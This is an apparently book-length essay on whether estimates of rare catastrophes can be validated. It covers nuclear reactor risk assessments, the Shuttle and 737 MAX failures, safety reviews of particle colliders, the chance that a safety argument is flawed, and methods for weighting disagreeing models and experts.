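Three accidents are thus compatible with an average of 1 in 10,000, and practically rule out an average of 1 in 100,000. If the three Fukushima reactors are counted separately, the total is five, and even 1 in 10,000 looks doubtful because it would produce that many accidents only 2% of the time. But the formula doesn't apply to that count, because the Fukushima reactors did not fail independently. An assessment that treats each reactor on a site separately can give the right frequency for each one and still miss the chance of losing three in the same week.

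The middle row is close to a real prediction. Norman Rasmussen, who led the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, put the median frequency of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 a year and thought the true value might be ten times higher or lower. Three Mile Island followed in 1979, when reactors of the type he had studied, cooled by ordinary water, had run for only about 700 years in total. Weinberg discusses the case in *Science and Its Limits*, his chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986). The chance of an accident that early was about 3% at Rasmussen's median and about 30% at the pessimistic end of his range, 1 in 2,000, so the accident fits the pessimistic end better than the median.

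Weinberg also noted that the Three Mile Island reactor differed from the ones Rasmussen's team had analysed, and that one could explain away most of the discrepancy in retrospect. That may be true, but one can find such explanations after nearly any accident.

Accident counts also depend on what people record. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette built their own database instead of relying directly on the official international scale for nuclear events. It had more than three times as many accidents as studies based solely on that scale. They argue that standard assessments have failed to anticipate some accidents properly, particularly cascades in which one failure leads to the next. A larger database improves the statistics on smaller accidents, but it can't add many meltdowns because so few have happened.

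### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew and failed often enough to test estimates of its risk fairly well. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* and its seven crew in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that NASA staff estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

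Feynman also had a base rate to compare with these figures. A safety official had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might get the risk below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable with the technology of the time.

The shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was less than one in a million. Few estimates of a rare catastrophe have been tested so clearly, and the result strongly favored the engineers' estimate.

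Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts estimated the risk of earlier flights by removing later safety improvements from their latest PRA. The result was roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. These are hindsight estimates rather than predictions, since the analysts already knew about the rubber seals that destroyed *Challenger* and the falling foam that doomed *Columbia*. The early figure may also be too high, because at a constant risk of 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was only 8%. Still, the estimates suggest that even the engineers' 1 in 100 was optimistic in 1986, and that a string of successes had made the shuttle look much safer than it was.

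### The second 737 MAX crash

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond, then estimated the remaining risk with its standard spreadsheet method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. It estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346. A congressional committee made the estimate public a year after the FAA produced it.

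The FAA spread its estimate of 15 crashes over some 45 years and a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were flying at the time. On those figures, the chance of another crash within five months was about 1 or 2 in 100. A crash did occur in that time, but an unlikely event doesn't by itself prove the estimate wrong.

The assumption about pilots is easier to criticise. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault correctly. When it made the estimate, two crews were known to have met the fault in service. One had survived with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, and the other had crashed. Two cases are very little evidence, and the reminder to pilots should have improved the odds. But these cases were the only direct evidence about the number that most affected the result, and they suggested a failure rate well above 1 in 100. After the Ethiopian crash,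 two of the three crews known to have met the fault had crashed.

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the method. Their 2022 report recommended that the FAA model human responses more systematically, state how uncertain its results are, and have the method independently reviewed. The first two recommendations matter most here, because assuming one failure in ten instead of one in a hundred would have raised the estimate to about 150 crashes.

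### Can anyone validate the very low figures?

Weinberg had proposed a general answer long before these cases. He used "trans-science" for questions that people can state in scientific terms but science can't answer. In his 1986 chapter, he assigned events to science if their probabilities can be stated precisely and to trans-science if their probabilities are highly uncertain, though he called the line between them fuzzy. One of his examples is whether a small dose of radiation, 100 millirems, causes mutations in mice. An experimenter would need many millions of mice to find out, and would still have to guess how far the result applied to people.

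He was more hopeful about estimating the frequency of accidents than their consequences. Every reactor-year without a meltdown lowers the upper limit on the frequency, so time, in his words, "annihilates uncertainty". He calculated that if 500 light-water reactors reached the year 2000 without another core melt, one could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, which is another application of the rule of three. There were fewer than 500 such reactors, but they had no further core melt by 2000.

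Waiting doesn't help as much in testing estimates of consequences. The worst accident in Rasmussen's study would have caused an estimated 1,500 cancers a year among 10 million people, almost all from doses too low for anyone to measure the effect. Weinberg suggested reporting the total dose to lightly exposed people and leaving out the number of deaths. Assessors could easily do that, and it would keep readers from mistaking a guess about low doses for a forecast.

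Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, are much more critical of such estimates. They accept that engineers' claims usually deserve trust, because people can see that bridges stand up and cars start. Engineers can also measure the reliability of most machines in service. They can't do this for a reactor, so they have to infer its reliability from tests, theories and models of how the parts interact. A claim of extreme reliability then requires all of these to be almost perfect, since over millions of years even a small error in one of them can become the main cause of accidents. Downer and Ramana add that engineers use the same knowledge to design the reactor and to assess it, so a misunderstanding can both make the reactor less safe and make the estimated probability of an accident too low.

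Their example is the AP1000, an American reactor that relies on gravity and natural air flow for emergency cooling. Its manufacturer, Westinghouse, calculated one core melt in 2.4 million reactor-years. Showing this from experience would take about seven million reactor-years without a melt, by the rule of three. That would be about 18,000 years if all of the world's roughly 400 reactors were AP1000s.

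The cooling system depends on a concrete and steel building that must survive earthquakes. John Ma, an NRC structural engineer, formally dissented from the agency's approval of the design in 2010. The sections that were to make up about 60% of the building's wall had failed one of the agreed tests for brittleness, and Westinghouse lacked the facilities for another. It substituted a computer simulation based on tests of similar structures, with extra margins for error. Ma objected that the software was meant for regular structures, not for sections joined together, and that nobody could tell which margins were cautious without the missing test.

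NRC staff answered that the failed test was not designed for this type of wall, that earthquakes mostly load such a wall in a different direction, and that the testing code was not compulsory. They also wrote that they had no basis for rejecting the simulation without specific information that it was materially wrong. Downer and Ramana conclude that procedure, rather than evidence, settled the dispute. They argue that readers can't tell from a figure of one in 2.4 million years that such a dispute took place. They don't claim that the AP1000 is less safe than other reactors.

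Parts of their case go too far. They say that accidents have been more frequent than officials estimated "by orders-of-magnitude". Three in 15,000 reactor-years is twice the rate of 1 in 10,000 and twenty times the rate of 1 in 100,000, so the claim is true only of the lower estimates. They also think it almost nonsensical to be nearly certain that a reactor won't fail but only 80% certain of the probability of failure. Such a statement makes sense under Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between a frequency and somebody's confidence in it, and regulators would benefit from hearing statements like it more often. The NRC also doesn't license reactors on the calculation alone.

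### What the ranking is worth

Defenders of PRA reply that the total was never its main purpose. In a report for the NRC, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) asked why PRA is still needed now that Fukushima and other accidents have supplied real data, and they described it as a tool to support decisions. A worldwide count of meltdowns can't be used to rank the weaknesses of one plant. Downer and Ramana themselves report that leading assessment experts, when talking to one another, prefer to treat PRA as a way to compare design options. Downer and Ramana complain that the NRC presents it to the public as something firmer.

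Keith Miller, a British safety consultant who gave up quantified risk assessment after using it for ten years, argues in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (2018) that the rankings are unreliable too. If two risks are estimated at 5 and 4, each give or take 1, the first could be larger by 3 or smaller by 1, so the comparison is less certain than either number. If instead a shared error might have made both figures ten times too large, the difference between them is also uncertain by a factor of ten.

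The second half of this argument proves less than Miller suggests, because an error shared by all the estimates doesn't change their ranking, and an owner deciding what to fix first needs only the ranking. The first half is a real difficulty. Miller adds that data on leaks in the oil and chemical industries come overwhelmingly from worn seals and loose gaskets, which rarely cause disasters. Some companies have welded pipes together to lower their calculated risk, although bolted joints make equipment easier to isolate and inspect. If he is right about the effect, the ranking led these companies to make their plants less safe.

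The ammonia exercise allows a rough check. Lauridsen and colleagues report good agreement on ranking among the six teams that calculated frequencies, but they base this on the first round. In the second round, all six teams ranked the same accident, a broken ship's unloading arm, as the most frequent, but they named four different accidents for second place. Four teams put the rupture of a truck's tank last, while another put it fourth out of eleven. So separate teams may well agree on the worst problem, and an owner who fixes it first has probably spent the money well, but the order further down the list depends a good deal on who did the work.

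The other common reply is that a worldwide count mixes old plants with improved ones. Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986, had a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, and owners elsewhere changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island. Counting those accidents would overstate a new reactor's risk, just as the shuttle's early record would overstate the risk of its last flights. But each improvement also leaves fewer years of relevant operation to count. If a design has run for 100 reactor-years without a meltdown, that record shows only that its meltdown rate is probably below about 3 in 100 per reactor-year. And if analysts exclude every accident whose cause the industry has since fixed, they will have hardly any left to count, whatever the true rate.

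Downer and Ramana's central criticism therefore still holds for the very low totals. Experience can refute such a figure, as it refuted the shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000, but neither experience nor agreement among several teams can confirm a figure of one in 2.4 million years. This matters little to an owner choosing which pump to replace, but a government deciding whether to put a reactor near a large city, or how far out to plan for evacuation, needs the total to be roughly right.

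## How much can a one-in-a-billion estimate be trusted?

Westinghouse's estimate of one core melt in 2.4 million reactor-years can be trusted only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The same is true of every calculated risk, but assessors seldom say how likely their reasoning is to be sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that when a calculated risk is very low, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter far more than the calculated figure.

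### Adding the chance of a flaw

Suppose that a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let *X* stand for the catastrophe and *A* for the report's argument being sound. The report then gives P(*X*|*A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A regulator needs P(*X*), the probability all told, and the rules of probability connect the two:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

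Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report's argument looks very solid and puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the overall probability. With the report's own figure included, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

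The same correction hardly changes estimates of larger risks. It would raise an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the NRC's guideline for core damage, by about 1%.

An obvious complaint is that both of the new numbers are guesses. They are, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance, if the report's figure is one in a billion |
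|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1.1 in a billion |

So nobody should quote "one in a million" as the corrected risk. But a regulator who wants to rely on the original figure needs a reason to believe something like the last row. Ord and colleagues apply the same doubt to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that regulators should take such reports at face value, the estimate would still be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

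The chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, P(*X*|not *A*), is the harder number to estimate. It is roughly the risk the regulator would have assumed without the argument. For reactors, she can use the historical record of about three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000 per reactor per year. Suppose she thinks Westinghouse's argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, and assumes that the AP1000 would in that case be no safer than the average reactor. Her estimate becomes about 1 in 400,000 a year, nearly six times Westinghouse's. She would have no such record for a machine unlike any before it.

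Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, since a flawed argument may have exaggerated the danger. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall very little in absolute terms. A flaw that guaranteed safety would reduce the total in the example by a tenth of a percent, whereas a flaw that left a one-in-a-thousand risk would multiply it by a thousand. The possibility of exaggeration matters more when the report gives a deliberately pessimistic upper limit, because the true risk may then be far lower or even zero.

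### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculations work out the paths. The argument is sound only if all three hold up:

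P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

"Adequate" here means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory, for example, is wrong in detail but accurate enough for many problems. The division also covers mistakes in arithmetic or code. The usual distinction between parameter and model uncertainty leaves these out, and verification is meant to find them.

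"Probing the Improbable" gives error rates only for calculations. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and on that basis the paper treats one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess for risk assessors. It also cites a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found about 11% of the statistical results flawed.

The evidence on errors in models and theories consists of individual cases rather than error rates. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The underlying theory was sound, but the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His error was in the theory, which didn't include the extra heat from radioactivity because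 it had not yet been discovered.

Retraction rates are one way to estimate how often whole arguments are flawed. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

None of these error rates is a good proxy for the rate in safety reports. A nurse on a busy ward has less time to check a calculation than a physicist. Most of the flaws behind the 11% figure were rounding and copying errors, which seldom overturn a conclusion, but the formula uses only the rate of flaws that do overturn one. Retraction counts leave out many serious errors and include cases of misconduct. Ord and colleagues also acknowledge that mistakes may be less common in the hard sciences than in applied ones.

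Particle physics itself offers a closer comparison. In 2007 a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, burst during a test. The director of the laboratory that built the unit admitted that four engineering reviews had missed a simple imbalance of forces, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017). One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it makes a rate of one in a million hard to believe.

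### Strange matter at Brookhaven

Physicists have had to argue in public about such estimates for particle colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory smashes gold nuclei together to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. Some people worried that it might make a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert all the ordinary matter it touched. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, describes the fear that it would grow slowly and overtake the planet after many years.

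For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, strangelets would have to be able to carry a negative charge so that they attracted nuclei, and the collider would have to be able to make them. In the safety review for Brookhaven, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) considered the theoretical case against these conditions strong enough to exclude a disaster.

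They also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon should no longer exist. This cosmic-ray argument is attractive because it seems to need no theory of strange matter.

When a cosmic ray hits a body at rest, whatever it creates flies onward at great speed and may break up or pass straight through, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave their products nearly at rest. To account for this difference, a second team, led by Alvaro de Rújula for CERN, the European laboratory that runs the LHC, considered cosmic rays colliding with one another in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would explode. The team concluded from the observed number of exploding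 stars that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this reasoning. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly limit that the steps were meant to establish.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out an error in the argument. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Their corrected limit, below 1 in a trillion a year, was lower than the de Rújula team's. This is somewhat reassuring about P(*X*|not *A*), because the conclusion held despite the flaw in the argument, but the correction depends on a complicated model of how planets form.

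### How low is low enough?

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways the cosmic-ray limits could fail, while accepting that these did not affect the theoretical arguments. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked what limit would be low enough, a question that nobody seemed to have examined seriously. He multiplied the de Rújula team's limit, 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years, by the 6 billion people then alive, which gives 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

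De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". But his team had also written that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in a billion a year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

Busza and colleagues had made a similar slip. Their first version included a limit of about 1 in 10,000 over ten years and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they recalculated the limit as 1 in 100,000, removed the reassurance and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, takes the original phrase as evidence of how much risk the physicists would accept. Kent suspects they were simply confused, which seems likelier given that they thought theory had already ruled out the disaster. More troublingly, as Kent understood it, the government had approved the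 collider based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

Kent took his standard from British rules on radioactive waste, under which an accident that might kill about five people should have a yearly chance below one in a million. Keeping expected deaths at the same level when everyone on Earth is at risk gives a limit of about 1 in a million billion a year. Kent estimated that the limit should be 10 million times lower if future generations count too.

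Kent stresses that the physicists had calculated upper limits, and that everything they found was consistent with a risk of zero. The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit based only on the evidence from exploding stars. He deliberately left open whether the theoretical arguments were reassuring enough.

### Would this forbid everything?

If every argument has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the flaw formula implies that no report can show that a risk is below Kent's standard of 1 in a million billion unless the catastrophe was already almost that improbable without the report. Taken literally, this might forbid every new experiment. Physicists at the time made fun of the idea, and one told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance of the LHC making dragons that might eat us.

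Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way that dropping it could destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two worries cancel out. The same reasoning applies to the dragons. Johnson adds that critics of the LHC relied on a specific mechanism drawn from published physics, not on the bare possibility that anything might happen.

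But for that reason the pencil doesn't help with colliders. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which is about AI, Price (2023) defends the rule that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He grants that the rule could prohibit almost anything if the claimed harm is big enough. He suggests relying on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, but with colliders, most of the experts disagreed with those people.

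Kent has two better replies. He argues that research can lower the limits, for instance by testing the new physics cautiously before running the full experiment. Kent also concedes that if tiny chances of catastrophe count, so do tiny chances that an experiment leads to a discovery that saves many lives. This concession is probably the best answer to the charge of forbidding everything, but it also means that expected deaths alone can't settle whether to go ahead.

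### Black holes at CERN, and what a second argument adds

The Brookhaven reviewers had also stated that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has hidden extra dimensions. A CERN panel answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody has observed. Then William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned it. CERN stopped relying solely on Hawking radiation. Johnson, who recounts this history, overstates the change by writing that CERN stopped relying on it.

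In CERN's next safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected black holes to evaporate, but they also used evidence from cosmic rays. They estimated that about 250,000 cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision strike the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10²² over 4.5 billion years. The LHC's two main detectors were expected to record about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in total, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of the whole experiment about a hundred thousand times.

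The difficulty about speed applies here too, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly through the Earth while one made in a collider stayed behind. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with it in layers:

- A black hole made from ordinary particles should be able to decay back into them, in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
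- If it didn't decay, it would usually carry an electric charge, because the particles that formed it did. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both are still here.
- If it neither decayed nor kept its charge, its growth would depend on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. Below about 20 nanometres, it would grow too slowly to matter within the solar system's lifetime. Above that, it might consume the Earth sooner, but similar black holes would also have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars, which can stop even uncharged ones. White dwarfs a billion years old exist, and this rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres.

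The last two ranges overlap, so every distance falls within at least one of them. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

Extra layers reduce the risk much less when they share flaws. Suppose that two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance if both are. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the earlier example falls from one in a million to two in a billion. If a tenth of the flaws are shared, as with the pumps, the overall risk falls only to about one in 10 million.

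The argument from charge may add more assurance than an independent argument would, because an error that defeats the first layer, evaporation, would strengthen it. A black hole would shed its charge through a quantum process much like Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about that kind of process, black holes might not evaporate, but they would probably keep their charge and stop inside the Earth. The white dwarfs add separate evidence from astronomy. Still, two people did all of this work in a single paper, so the same blind spot could affect all of it. At Brookhaven the arguments were less separate. The cosmic-ray limits used theoretical assumptions about strangelets, and Kent notes that a mistaken theory could undermine both the limits and the theoretical arguments.

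Ord and colleagues praised the layered approach but did not think it settled the matter. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without a substantial argument, but at least the start of one exists. Busza and colleagues observed that, for strangelets, finding a way around the limits does not make a disaster more likely, and a dangerous black hole would need extra dimensions, no decay, no charge and rapid growth all at once. These points could well put the chance below 0.15%, although nobody can simply multiply the probabilities of the conditions, because one gap in physicists' understanding might mean that several of them hold.

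### What a court could examine

Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help judge its risks, and the acceptable level of risk to be agreed well in advance. Such experts are scarce. About half of the world's particle physicists use CERN, according to Johnson, and many of the others know those who do. Mangano worked at CERN, and Giddings was expecting a visiting position there. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes that CERN had presented its 2003 panel as independent but never made that claim for the 2008 group. Ellis later told *Physics World* that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion".

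Johnson proposes that a judge who can't check the physics should examine the people and the process instead. The judge would consider how new and unsettled the theory is, how many assumptions and calculations could contain mistakes, whether the scientists' culture encourages them to overlook danger, whether they have conflicts of interest, and whether anyone may have lied. He found no sign of dishonesty in CERN's safety work, but thought a court might find the assessment unpersuasive because its authors had ties to CERN and its rationale kept changing.

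The changing rationale can be read the other way. Giddings had co-written one of the papers showing that the LHC might make black holes, and according to *The Black Hole Case*, he took up the safety question because that paper had raised so many other questions. He was an insider working on a problem he had helped find, which is a conflict of interest but also how science normally corrects itself.

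A larger limitation of Johnson's test is that all five factors concern the chance that the safety argument is flawed and are almost no help in estimating the chance of catastrophe if it is. Johnson borrows error rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 from other sciences and treats them as the main part of an upper limit on the LHC's risk. The limit is valid, but the risk would be that high only if disaster were certain whenever a safety argument was flawed. A judge would still have to ask physicists how likely disaster would be if the argument failed, and they would mostly be the same physicists who made the argument.

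## How can disagreement between models be carried into the estimate and the decision?

Suppose the invented two-pump reactor stands near a geological fault, and geologists disagree about whether the fault can still move. Under model A it can't, and earthquakes would cause a large early release of radioactivity about once in a million years. Under model B it can, and earthquakes would cause such a release about once in a thousand years. The assessors find A much more convincing, so they give it a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. The NRC's guideline for large early releases is once in 100,000 years.

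The weighted average, or mean, is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001009

or about 1 in 10,000 a year, and some 99% of it comes from model B. The median stays at one in a million, because A alone carries more than half of the weight. The reactor therefore passes on its median and exceeds the limit tenfold on its mean, although both figures summarise the same two opinions.

The mean is the chance of a release next year for somebody who doesn't know which model is right, even though nobody in the dispute believes that releases happen once in 10,000 years. The sum has the same form as the correction for a flawed safety argument. The mean depends heavily on the weights given to the models. In the table, the assessors are 95% confident that the true frequency doesn't exceed the 95th percentile.

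| Weight on model B | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 in a million | 1 in 167,000 | 1 in a million |
| 4% | 1 in a million | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,000 |

The mean crosses the limit when the weight on B reaches about 0.9%. The assessors therefore only have to decide whether B deserves a weight above about 1%, which is much easier than choosing between 5% and 20%.

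### Changing the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis does not use weights. Assessors calculate the result under each model and see whether the choice of model affects the decision. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) gives the example of MELCOR and MAAP, two computer codes that simulate how a reactor core melts. The codes make different assumptions about, for example, how far solid debris can block a flow path. Both perform well against the available data, and there is little data that could settle their differences. An analyst can run both and check whether the results differ enough to affect the decision.

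If the reactor met the limit even under model B, the regulator could make a decision without waiting for the geologists to agree. But when the choice of model changes whether the reactor meets the limit, the regulator has two answers and no guidance on how much weight to give each.

The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst tries. Drouin and colleagues observe that analysts commonly multiply a doubtful number by 2, 5 or 10, and insist that the factor needs a justification. For a backup battery, they suggest testing a life 50% longer, in case operators switch off unneeded equipment, or 50% shorter, in case operators try to do so and fail. Testing assumptions one at a time can also miss combinations. If two doubtful assumptions could each raise a one-in-a-million estimate fivefold, either one alone gives 1 in 200,000, which is within the limit, but both together give 1 in 40,000,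 which exceeds it.

### Logic trees and the earthquake panels

Earthquake specialists routinely use weights, which they organise in a logic tree. Each fork in the tree is a disputed question, each branch is a possible answer with a weight, and each path through the tree is a complete model. An invented tree for another site has two disputes. The assessors give a weight of 0.6 to the view that large earthquakes are rare there and 0.4 to the view that they are common. They give 0.7 to weak shaking at the site and 0.3 to strong shaking.

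| Path | Weight | Releases per million years | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earthquakes, weak shaking | 0.42 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rare earthquakes, strong shaking | 0.18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Common earthquakes, weak shaking | 0.28 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Common earthquakes, strong shaking | 0.12 | 100 | 12 |
| Total | 1 | | 17 |

The mean is about 1 in 59,000 a year, and 70% of it comes from one path with 12% of the weight. Real trees have many more forks, but the mean is calculated the same way.

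The weights make sense only if exactly one branch at each fork is right, or nearly so. No weighting scheme can account for a possibility that has no branch. In practice, the branches also overlap. If five equations for ground shaking come from one set of recordings and a sixth comes from another, equal weights give the first set five-sixths of the total weight. To address this, analysts working on the central and eastern United States sorted similar equations into clusters and weighted both the clusters and the equations within them. They based the weights partly on how well the equations matched recorded earthquakes.

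Someone must also choose the weights for the models. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated earthquake hazards for nuclear sites in the eastern half of the country and got widely different results. Their median estimates were closer than their mean estimates, partly because one of Livermore's ground-motion experts favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the other experts' models. The two-model example is a simplified version of that dispute.

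The sponsors of the two studies and the NRC set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to sort this out. It concluded in 1997 that the worst pitfalls in such studies were more often procedural than technical, and proposed a procedure with four levels of effort:

- At Level 1, a small team reviews the published models and data and builds the logic tree.
- At Level 2, the team also questions the scientists who produced them.
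- At Level 3, those scientists argue their cases in workshops, and a panel of reviewers follows the study from the start.
- At Level 4, several experts or teams each build their own tree, and a facilitator combines the results.

The SSHAC procedure separates *proponents*, who argue for a model, from *evaluators*, who must weigh every model, including their own. The weights are meant to reflect the range of technically defensible interpretations and are not set by vote. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised the NRC's instructions for the procedure. NRC staff have taken part in a Level 2 study of how the ground under a site alters shaking.

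The workshops can remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding, as the second round of the European ammonia exercise did for the ruptured pipe. They also leave a record of why each branch got its weight. But the procedure doesn't test whether the evaluators assign weights well, and a persuasive speaker can sway the whole group. A regulator would also want to know whether another team following the same steps would get the same answer, but a Level 4 study takes too long to repeat often.

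Switzerland tried Level 4 for its nuclear sites between 2000 and 2004 in PEGASOS, a project that the plants' owners paid for. *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (Klügel, 2005) criticised how the project had used the procedure, and *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005) answered him. Most of the people best qualified to judge the procedure have helped to run it. Two of the ten people who signed the reply, Coppersmith and Bommer, later co-wrote the NRC's 2018 guidelines.

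### Scoring the experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Each expert answers the real questions and perhaps ten "seed" questions whose answers the analysts know. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high number for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the expert's confidence is justified, the truth should fall below the low number 5% of the time, between the low and middle numbers 45% of the time, between the middle and high numbers 45% of the time, and above the high number 5% of the time.

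To measure the departure from this pattern, the analyst calculates

I = Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

where *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each range and *p* is the share that should have. With *N* questions, 2*N* × I roughly follows a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

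Suppose ten true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across one geologist's four ranges. Her calibration score is 0.83. For a second geologist they fall 2, 3, 2 and 3, so half of them lie outside the two middle ranges, which should have held nine-tenths. His score is 0.014. Cooke then multiplies each calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't win by giving uselessly wide ones. Even if the second geologist's information score is twice the first's, the first gets 97% of the weight. Experts who score below a chosen cutoff get none.

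This targets the overconfidence seen in the European comparisons of risk assessments. Research on combining judgements gives the method some support, because a group tends to do better than its average member. The group's best member often does better still, so it would help to know who that is. In the same research, a plain average of separate judgements has generally done at least as well as procedures in which experts interact, which counts somewhat against SSHAC's workshops.

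The weakness is in the seed questions. An analyst can test a geologist on how hard the ground shook in past earthquakes but can't test anyone on whether this fault will move, and skill at the first question may not carry over to the second. With only ten questions, luck can also affect the scores.

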